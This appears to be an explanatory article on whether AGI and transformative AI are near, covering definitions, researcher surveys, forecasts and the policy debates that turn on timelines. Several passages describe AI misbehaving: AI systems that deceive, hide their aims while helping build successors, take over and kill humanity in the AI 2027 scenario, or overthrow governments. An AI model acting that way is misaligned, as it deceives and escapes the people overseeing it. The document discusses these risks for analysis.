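# Whether AGI and transformative AI are near, and why the debate about AI's impact turns on it

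## What is being predicted when someone says AGI or transformative AI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess. Transformative AI is AI that would change society as much as farming or industry did. Company heads, researchers, economists and governments disagree about whether either is near, which usually means within about ten years. Much of what they argue about jobs, safety and regulation depends on their answer.

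In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser traces the term AGI to a group of researchers who still hoped to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when their colleagues dismissed such talk as crankery. Business leaders adopted the term later, and its meaning shifted. By some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago, while by others, AI still lacks essential abilities. A predicted date is therefore of little use unless the reader knows what kind of machine the forecaster had in mind, what was supposed to happen by that date, and how likely the forecaster thought it was.

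### The terms and where they part

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), and the principles that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less weight on AGI. The charter's definition doesn't specify which work counts and sets no condition on cost. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) require AI to match people rather than outperform them. People commonly use the term in a similar sense, to mean AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people.

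High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known series, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. It defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Doing every task is a much harder test than doing most of them. A system that beats people at law, accounting, programming and design but cannot install the wiring in a new house, one of the tasks AI Impacts asked about, would fall short of HLMI. It would still be AGI by OpenAI's charter if desk work makes up most of the valuable work in the economy. A machine that could do everything, but at ten times a human wage, would also fall short of HLMI. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for machines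 that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", so the two surveys' dates for HLMI are not interchangeable.

Full automation of labour, another milestone from the AI Impacts surveys, is defined by occupations instead of tasks. It is reached once engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The machines need not exist yet, so an economy in which every employee still had a job could meet the definition.

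Transformative AI shifts attention from what a machine can do to what follows from it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and gave it two definitions. Roughly, it is AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the detailed version, any one of these is enough:

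- AI that could do, unaided, all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

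An AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to repeat the Scientific Revolution could be transformative without being AGI, since it might be useless at everything else. Whether an AGI would be transformative depends on the definition of transformative AI. An AGI that never left the laboratory would meet the clause about jobs as soon as it worked, but it wouldn't meet the rough definition until the world outside had changed. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other.

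Superintelligence is the most demanding of these terms. Bostrom, a philosopher, defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* (quoted by Karnofsky) as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A system as good as a competent professional in every field would be AGI but not superintelligence. A pocket calculator isn't superintelligent either, because it is superhuman only at arithmetic. Musser points out that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. However, many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

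### Capability, deployment and a changed society

Someone who predicts AGI may mean that a laboratory will have such a system, that firms will use it, or that it will change society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish these events. A capability exists once an AI system has it, most likely inside the company that developed the system. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. The transformation of society begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. AI researchers typically forecast capability and economists typically forecast transformation, so a researcher who expects "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

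One person can hold both views. Suppose a forecaster thinks it as likely as not that some company will have AGI by 2030. She also thinks that hospitals, courts and factories will need years to rebuild their procedures around it, and that figures for output and employment will barely move until most of them have done so. As a yardstick she takes the electrification of American manufacturing, where, by the account of Sarma and colleagues, productivity gains across the sector trailed first adoption by two to four decades. That puts her date for a changed economy between 2050 and 2070. She can truthfully say that she expects AGI very soon, and just as truthfully that she doubts AI will transform society soon. (Whether software should spread as slowly as electric motors did is a separate dispute.)

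The events don't have to happen in this order. A system that is very good at breaking into computers can do damage before anyone sells it as a product, and Karnofsky's research AI could change society without AGI ever existing.

### How to read a forecast

A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for each future year, the chance that AI will have passed the milestone by then. The median date is the year in which that chance reaches 50%. AI Impacts asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. For HLMI, the averaged curve reached 50% in 2047. That would happen if every respondent's curve were at 50% in that year, or if half were at 95% and the other half at 5%.

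The rest of the forecast matters as much as the median. The same respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, four years after the survey. A journalist could accurately report either that AI researchers saw a real chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2027, or that they did not expect it before the middle of the century.

"AGI in two years" is ambiguous in the same way. One speaker means that two years is the median estimate, while another means that the chance of AGI by then is about 10%, which is enough to act on. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought high-certainty forecasts were impossible, but still planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for his organisation. Other percentages are estimates of progress. When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described himself in 2026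 as "70 to 80% there" on AGI, as R&D World reported, he was estimating how much of the distance AI had already covered, not the chance that AGI would arrive by a particular date.

Conditions attached to a forecast can move the median a long way. Some forecasters give a date "conditional on arrival before 2100", which means that they set aside every future in which AGI comes later or never. If T is the year of arrival, the conditional chance of arrival by year t is

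P(T ≤ t | T < 2100) = P(T ≤ t) / P(T < 2100)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and a 40% chance by 2050. Her median date, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, is 2050 (0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5), even though she thinks AGI probably won't arrive by then. Her unconditional median is the later year by which she gives AGI a 50% chance. A colleague who gives AGI a 40% chance before 2100 and a 20% chance by 2050 has the same conditional median (0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5), but he thinks AGI probably won't arrive this century.

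### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

AI Impacts asked researchers about human-level performance in two ways, one about tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and one about occupations (full automation of labour). In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. Their aggregate forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

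The gap also appeared in the first survey in the series, conducted in 2016 and published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The averaged forecast of the 352 researchers who responded put full automation 122 years away.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
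| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 10% date for full automation, meanwhile, hardly moved: about 2036 in the first survey and 2037 in the 2023 one.

Taken literally, the researchers' answers are inconsistent. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation by any given year should be at least as likely as HLMI by that year. Yet the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116. These answers can be consistent only if an occupation is more than its tasks, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is debatable.

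The HLMI and full automation questions both told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and both excluded work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The gap between the two forecasts therefore shouldn't reflect a difference between what machines can do and what employers do with them. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was drafted by language models and checked by people, describe full automation as requiring deployment, but this contradicts the questionnaire. Respondents may still have misread the full automation question that way, which Grace and colleagues list as one possible cause of the gap.

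They list other possible explanations for the gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so fear of war or collapse may explain some of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if respondents thought such a disaster very likely. The question about full automation also came last, after respondents had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate, they may well have chosen a later date.

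The word "occupation" may also have made people think of physical work in a way that "task" did not. The occupations they named give this explanation little support, because computing and mathematical jobs came first with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

A smaller change in wording also moved the dates. Half the respondents were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied probabilities. The other half were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied years. The fixed-years group put HLMI 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so AI Impacts weighted them equally, and 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2057 and 2040. The survey gives no good reason to prefer 2047 or 2116, but the researchers of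 2023 look like believers in a mid-century arrival if only the first date is quoted and like sceptics if only the second is.

### How AGI can be both here and far off

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI." The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that he was responding to a definition Fridman called perhaps ridiculous, an AI able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang accepted it because Fridman had not required the company to last. He said an AI agent might write a small web service, sell it to a few billion people for 50 cents each and go out of business soon after. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Agents with that limitation fail the test for HLMI, which covers every task, but they might pass OpenAI's, which covers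 only most economically valuable work.

Huang made the claim again in September 2026, posting that "AGI has arrived" when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that Brockman closed the launch by welcoming his audience to the era of AGI. The same day, ARC Prize, the foundation behind a reasoning test on which Astra had just set a record, wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. Infobae attributes the disagreement to differing definitions. Some people use AGI for a system that handles well-specified tasks under human supervision, which is very probably what Brockman meant. Others reserve the term for a system that can be trusted to work unsupervised. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" fits the stricter use better.

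Some researchers judge by how a system learns. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, replies in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system would have to learn with far less text and computing power than today's models use. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls them "deeply flawed imitators" in R&D World and rejects the premise that AGI is close. Physical skill is another test. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), when Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

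On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", the strongest of these words. The order allows 60 days for a proposed legal definition. In the meantime, according to Infobae, the word covers whatever federal law already counts as AI, which means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. That includes a program that recommends films, which is nowhere near superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

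## Why does so much in the debate about AI's impact turn on this question?

What governments, companies and charities should do about AI today depends on how much time they have to prepare. A minister who expects AI to remake society by the early 2030s has to ask which laws and safeguards could be ready by then, while one who expects the change to take until the 2060s can watch what people do with AI and correct mistakes along the way. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, says that policymakers' views of where AI is heading shape which risks they put first and which remedies they favour, often without anyone stating those views.

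### The argument for urgency

People who want governments to act at once usually rely on three premises:

1. AI will probably transform society within about ten years.
2. Preparation takes so long that waiting for clear evidence would leave too little time for it.
3. Some of the possible effects are irreversible.

They conclude that preparation should start now, before anyone can be sure that it is necessary.

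Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND report on AGI forecasts, give examples of the second premise. Retraining programmes, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and funding for better unemployment insurance all take years of legislative and administrative work. Some heads of leading AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, many of the preparations the report describes may not be ready in time. The usual example for the third premise is loss of control over AI systems more capable than people, because people might have no way to regain it.

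Denying only the first premise removes part of the conclusion. Suppose a country needs eight years to set up an agency that can test advanced AI. If transformation is ten years away, legislators can spend two years gathering evidence before they begin, and if it is 40 years away, they can spend 32. They will still need the agency, but they no longer have a reason to create it before they have that evidence. The longer timeline most weakens the case for emergency powers and for restricting products because of harms nobody has yet observed.

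Other conclusions hold even if AGI is not near. If making advanced AI safe took 50 years of research, that research would be urgent even with transformative AI 40 years away. AI that falls well short of AGI could also help people break into computers or build biological weapons, so the case for precautions against those dangers doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

The three premises also leave out the cost of acting early and being wrong. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that only large companies can afford to follow, barriers to open-source development, and limits on AI tools that defenders need. A simple way to include such costs is to say that a measure is worth taking if

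p × B > (1 − p) × H

Here p is the chance that transformation comes soon, B is the harm that the measure would prevent in that case, and H is the harm that it would do otherwise. For someone who puts p at 50%, B only has to exceed H to justify the measure. At 10%, B has to be more than nine times H, and at 2%, more than 49 times. Anyone who counts human extinction among the possible harms may set B so high that even 2% is enough. Some people, such as Karnofsky in 2016, therefore favour early action even though they don't think transformation is likely to come soon.

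### Two forecasts from April 2025

Two texts published two weeks apart in April 2025 became the best-known statements of the opposing views. The first, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a forecast written as a story. A leading American company uses AI to do AI research, and within about a year its systems go from replacing programmers to being superintelligent, with China close behind. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues, and the AI has goals of its own and eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and switches to systems whose reasoning people can check. Humans stay in control, although a small group ends up with enormous power. *AI 2027* does not recommend either ending.

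Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, set out its general position in a later reply to critics, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to begin improving itself in the next two to ten years, and the resulting systems to overcome obstacles that now look decisive. The adopters who matter most in the scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption by hospitals or factories would do little to delay the outcome.

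The second text is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, because firms and institutions change slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they expect this even if AI's abilities continue to advance rapidly. Their argument against a near transformation is therefore compatible with near AGI. When the *AI 2027* group asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much as it did in 2025.

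Unlike *AI 2027*, their essay makes recommendations. Governments should pay for research that reduces uncertainty about AI's risks, and should help useful applications to spread. Their main strategy is resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, sorts the resilience measures into four groups:

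- protection for democratic institutions and civil society;
- the technical and policy skills that effective defences require;
- steps that help however AI develops;
- steps that make sense only if AI remains under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also tell governments to reject nonproliferation, by which they mean restricting who may build or release the most capable AI so that it stays in few hands.

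Narayanan and Kapoor also object to calculations like the one above. An insurer can work out the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its makers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would.

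The astronomers had seven years to take those measurements. Doing research first makes sense when the results will arrive before the event, so this dispute about method is partly about timing. AI Futures Project rejects the ideas that speculative risks should get low priority and that a risk must be immediate before anyone prepares for it.

### Which policies go with which forecast

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into types and link each type to policies. Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of today's systems to reach AGI with only small improvements in method. Paradigm-shift advocates think AGI requires new ideas but disagree about how radical those ideas must be. Economic sceptics accept that AI may advance quickly but doubt the economy will change as fast.

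| Type of forecaster | Expected date | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety; prepare for rapid change in society |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily; watch key indicators |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI; avoid the costs of preparing too much; fund varied approaches to AI |
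| Economic sceptic | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Treat capability and impact separately; respond to job losses as they appear |

The links in the table are plausible, but they come from reading the literature, not from asking forecasters what they want. Sarma and colleagues describe the types as idealised and say that many experts hold mixed views. Their report also mentions more direct evidence from wargames held in 2024, in which participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This suggests that beliefs about time affect policy choices, but the report's account doesn't separate their effect from that of the differing definitions.

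The first row of the table lists only safety and preparation, although Sarma and colleagues say elsewhere that scaling maximalism also drives investment in AI. An investor who builds data centres because they think AGI is near fits the type described in that row but not the policies listed for it.

### Jobs

A person who expects AI to automate a large share of office work within ten years wants support for workers in place before the layoffs begin. Sarma and colleagues warn that retraining might fail if automation happens that quickly, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time.

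Someone who expects slower change can let policy follow the figures for employment, wages and productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into supervising AI systems and specifying what they should do. A machine that can drive a truck may not replace the driver, they argue, because drivers also inspect their vehicles twice a day, secure and monitor their freight, make repairs, deal with customers and often unload. They still acknowledge substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, and they list massive job losses in particular occupations among the risks of normal AI.

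The wait-and-see approach still needs some early work, because a government can't expand a retraining programme that doesn't exist. The two sides disagree more about how large such programmes should be, and how soon they should be ready, than about whether to have them. People who expect slow change also worry that the benefits will arrive late. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They want reforms to remove similar obstacles to useful AI.

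### Loss of control

People who think superintelligence could arrive within ten years want researchers to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend, before then. They also want outsiders to examine new systems before release, since a system may be dangerous while still inside the company that built it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without fully aligning it. They recommend methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, continuous monitoring, automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety limit, and giving each program access only to what it needs. They also expect ordinary caution to filter out dangerous systems. If someone sent a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and no organisation would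 trust it with important decisions.

This is a reasonable account of how a hospital or a bank buys software, but it fits AI companies less well. AI Futures Project points out that these companies face little regulation, are skilled at using AI and quickly use their latest models in their own research. A system that hid its aims while helping to design its successor might do damage before any outside customer had tried it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem that developers can test for, and note that better AI also helps to detect it.

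People disagree about whether bad behaviour by AI will show up when little is at stake, before it can do great harm. Slower progress would make this more likely, because people would have more time to use each generation of AI before the next one arrived.

### Present harms and the charge of distraction

People and organisations that use AI for their own ends can cause bias, mass surveillance, growing inequality and the decline of the free press, even if AI never becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than the catastrophes. Someone who expects transformative AI soon may think these harms are just as real, but will probably give priority to dangers that could end humanity's chance to correct anything.

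A person who doubts that AGI is near may therefore want a good deal of regulation. According to a review of the essay in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that generative AI causes now or will cause soon, including misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

Critics of the AI safety movement often go further and say that talk of extinction distracts people from these harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that claim in a 2025 *PNAS* paper. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate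 harms. Across the experiments, respondents worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

The result counts against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of concern and direct it at whichever danger is in the news. But Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion after people read headlines, and did not examine institutions. Legislatures have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money for grants, so distant risks could still displace present ones there.

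### Regulation

The two sides conflict most directly over who should have access to powerful AI. People who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence have reason to limit the number of companies that can build advanced systems and to stop them from publishing their models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power, which is one of the main dangers if AI is a normal technology. They would rather encourage open-source AI, but acknowledge that this could be disastrous if the other side is right about superintelligence. They doubt that compromise will work here, although some measures, such as transparency rules, suit both views.

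Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), describes three features that make an intervention extraordinary. The intervention restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but haven't yet seen. It places the burden on companies whose tools others might misuse, instead of on those who misuse them. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. A measure may have only one or two of these features, but the more it has, the stronger the case for it should be.

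Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such measures would achieve much. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore cause a delay of a few months. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on the forecast. Three months would hardly matter if the change takes 40 years, but could matter a great deal if, as some people fear, AI systems go from human-level to far beyond it in less than a year.

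The essay was a response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with its authors that AI is affecting the labour market slowly, as a normal technology would. He disagrees with them about safety, because he thinks AI could quickly become dangerous in many fields, and that this may justify stopping companies from selling certain products.

His position is consistent, as Kapoor and Narayanan help to show. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Factories took forty years to benefit from electric power, but a similar delay with AI wouldn't stop one person with a capable model and a list of hospital computers. On misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue instead that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers if governments help them. They recommend screening orders for synthetic biological material, paying experts who find security flaws,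 and using AI to help test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids. Somebody who thinks attackers will gain more could want strict controls while expecting no transformation for decades.

### Rivalry between states

If AGI is near and gives its owner a decisive advantage, governments have reason to care who gets it first. They may try to build it first themselves, slow their rivals or negotiate limits. A government that expects slow change will worry more about whether its own firms and public services can use AI well. In support of the second view, Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that in past technological revolutions, power shifted towards countries that spread a new technology widely through their economies, whether or not they had pioneered it.

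Narayanan and Kapoor see no strong reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards, because most accidents would harm the country that allowed them. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But their analysis excludes military AI, the use that rival governments are likely to fear most, so the comparison can't show that a race between states is unlikely overall.

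### Research funding

Expectations about AI also affect which research gets funded. *On different worldviews*, a blog post by a grant recipient who leans towards the normal-technology view, says that much alignment research aims to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue. Its examples are calls for proposals from Open Philanthropy and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The author doubts that the normal-technology view inspires much research, because it is more like a default assumption than a position.

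That is one person's impression, and it understates the other side's programme. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call for studies that give professionals an AI tool and test whether it helps them in realistic work. They also want better data on how intensively people use AI, and research on defences outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails. A funder who expected superintelligence in 2030 might reasonably find these projects too slow or irrelevant.

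### Opposite demands from the same forecast

Believing that transformation is near raises the stakes and leaves less time to act, but it doesn't determine whether to speed up or slow down. In *AI 2027*, continuing the race leads to extinction. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, but concludes that the United States must not slow work on its defensive capabilities while its adversaries improve their offensive ones. The blogger adds that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, though for reasons that have more to do with AI not being normal. So people can agree about the date and disagree about policy, or the reverse.

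AI companies show the same range of attitudes. According to Sarma and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI could perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. That month he also published an essay on overcoming the risks of powerful AI, and in February his company released a new leading model. On the day of that release, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". In *AI 2027*, the danger starts with AI that builds better AI, and OpenAI presented an early form of this as an achievement.

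Governments can also respond in more than one way. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and built it around innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips too, a policy that Kapoor and Narayanan consider modest and one that reasonable people can disagree about.

Which direction a person favours depends on their other beliefs. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved has less reason to slow down than someone who thinks nobody knows how to do it, and someone who expects China to break any agreement has less reason to seek one. Values and interests matter too. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still differ in how they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation.

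## When do forecasters expect it, and how far apart are they?

In November 2026, some prominent forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within about a year. That spring, a panel of experts had put its median date for AGI in the middle of the century. Forecasters revise their predictions often, sometimes every few months, so it matters when they made a prediction as well as which year they named.

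### The latest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, who are skilled generalist forecasters. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both groups' answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers for the fourth time in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2047 median for HLMI that Sarma and colleagues described as the most recent is therefore one round out of date. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports.

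Other forecasts come from individuals and small groups. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought forward the dates of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Later in November, the podcaster Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads that group, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel's own forecast. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also gave Patel his forecast, which the blogger Zvi summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* sets out the probabilities of Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*. The figures from the forecasting website Metaculus come from its list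 of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026.

| Who | Made in | Milestone | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, from Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same group | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Not stated separately |
| Kokotajlo, from Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated |
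| Erdil, from Patel | November 2026 | The same intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil, from Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Christiano, from Zvi | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Nobody slows down |
| Patel, from The Long Game | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | Expected by 2030 | None stated |
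| Cybernews respondents, from Playtech | October 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | 66% say it exists or will within five years | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | The question's own tests |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | The question's own, harder tests |
| Alexander, from Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
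| Experts, from Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median 2050 | Median assumes arrival before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, from Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 | Median assumes arrival before 2100 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, from Sarma and colleagues | January 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | Possible within one or two years | None stated |
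| AI researchers, from Portfolio | December 2024 | HLMI | Median 2042 | None stated |
| Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun | 2026 | Human-level AI | Reject claims that it is close or already here; no date | None stated |

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capability once AI systems do the research that improves AI.

### Who answers the surveys

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published that year in one of six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate matters little if the people who reply think much like the people who don't. Most groups responded at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring, but within each group the people who replied may still hold different views about AGI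 from those who didn't.

The survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from, and this may make its forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. It's hard to know which group to trust more. Company researchers see systems before the public does, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to take jobs at AI companies.

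Forecasts still depend heavily on how the question is worded. The same respondents gave 2098 as their median for the automation of every occupation, 56 years after their median for HLMI, and AI Impacts still can't fully explain the gap.

FRI's panel faced a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's median of 2050 is also conditional on arrival before 2100. Without that condition, the chances are

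- by 2039: 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 75% = 60%

If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall median falls in the late 2050s. (The sum treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all, so it's only approximate.)

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. A vote gives the question a definite answer, but it also makes panellists predict their colleagues' judgments. Someone who expects the others to keep raising their standard for AGI should name a later year than the year she expects AGI herself. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, found an error FRI had made with another question of this kind, and FRI revised its report.

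The panel's median also doesn't show how unsure its members are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

Some widely quoted figures come from far fewer people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the chance that, in the next few years, AI will advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median forecast was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. These figures come from a pilot that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran with FRI and described in *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). The pilot had eight experts and ten superforecasters, so either median could have moved if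 one or two people had changed their minds.

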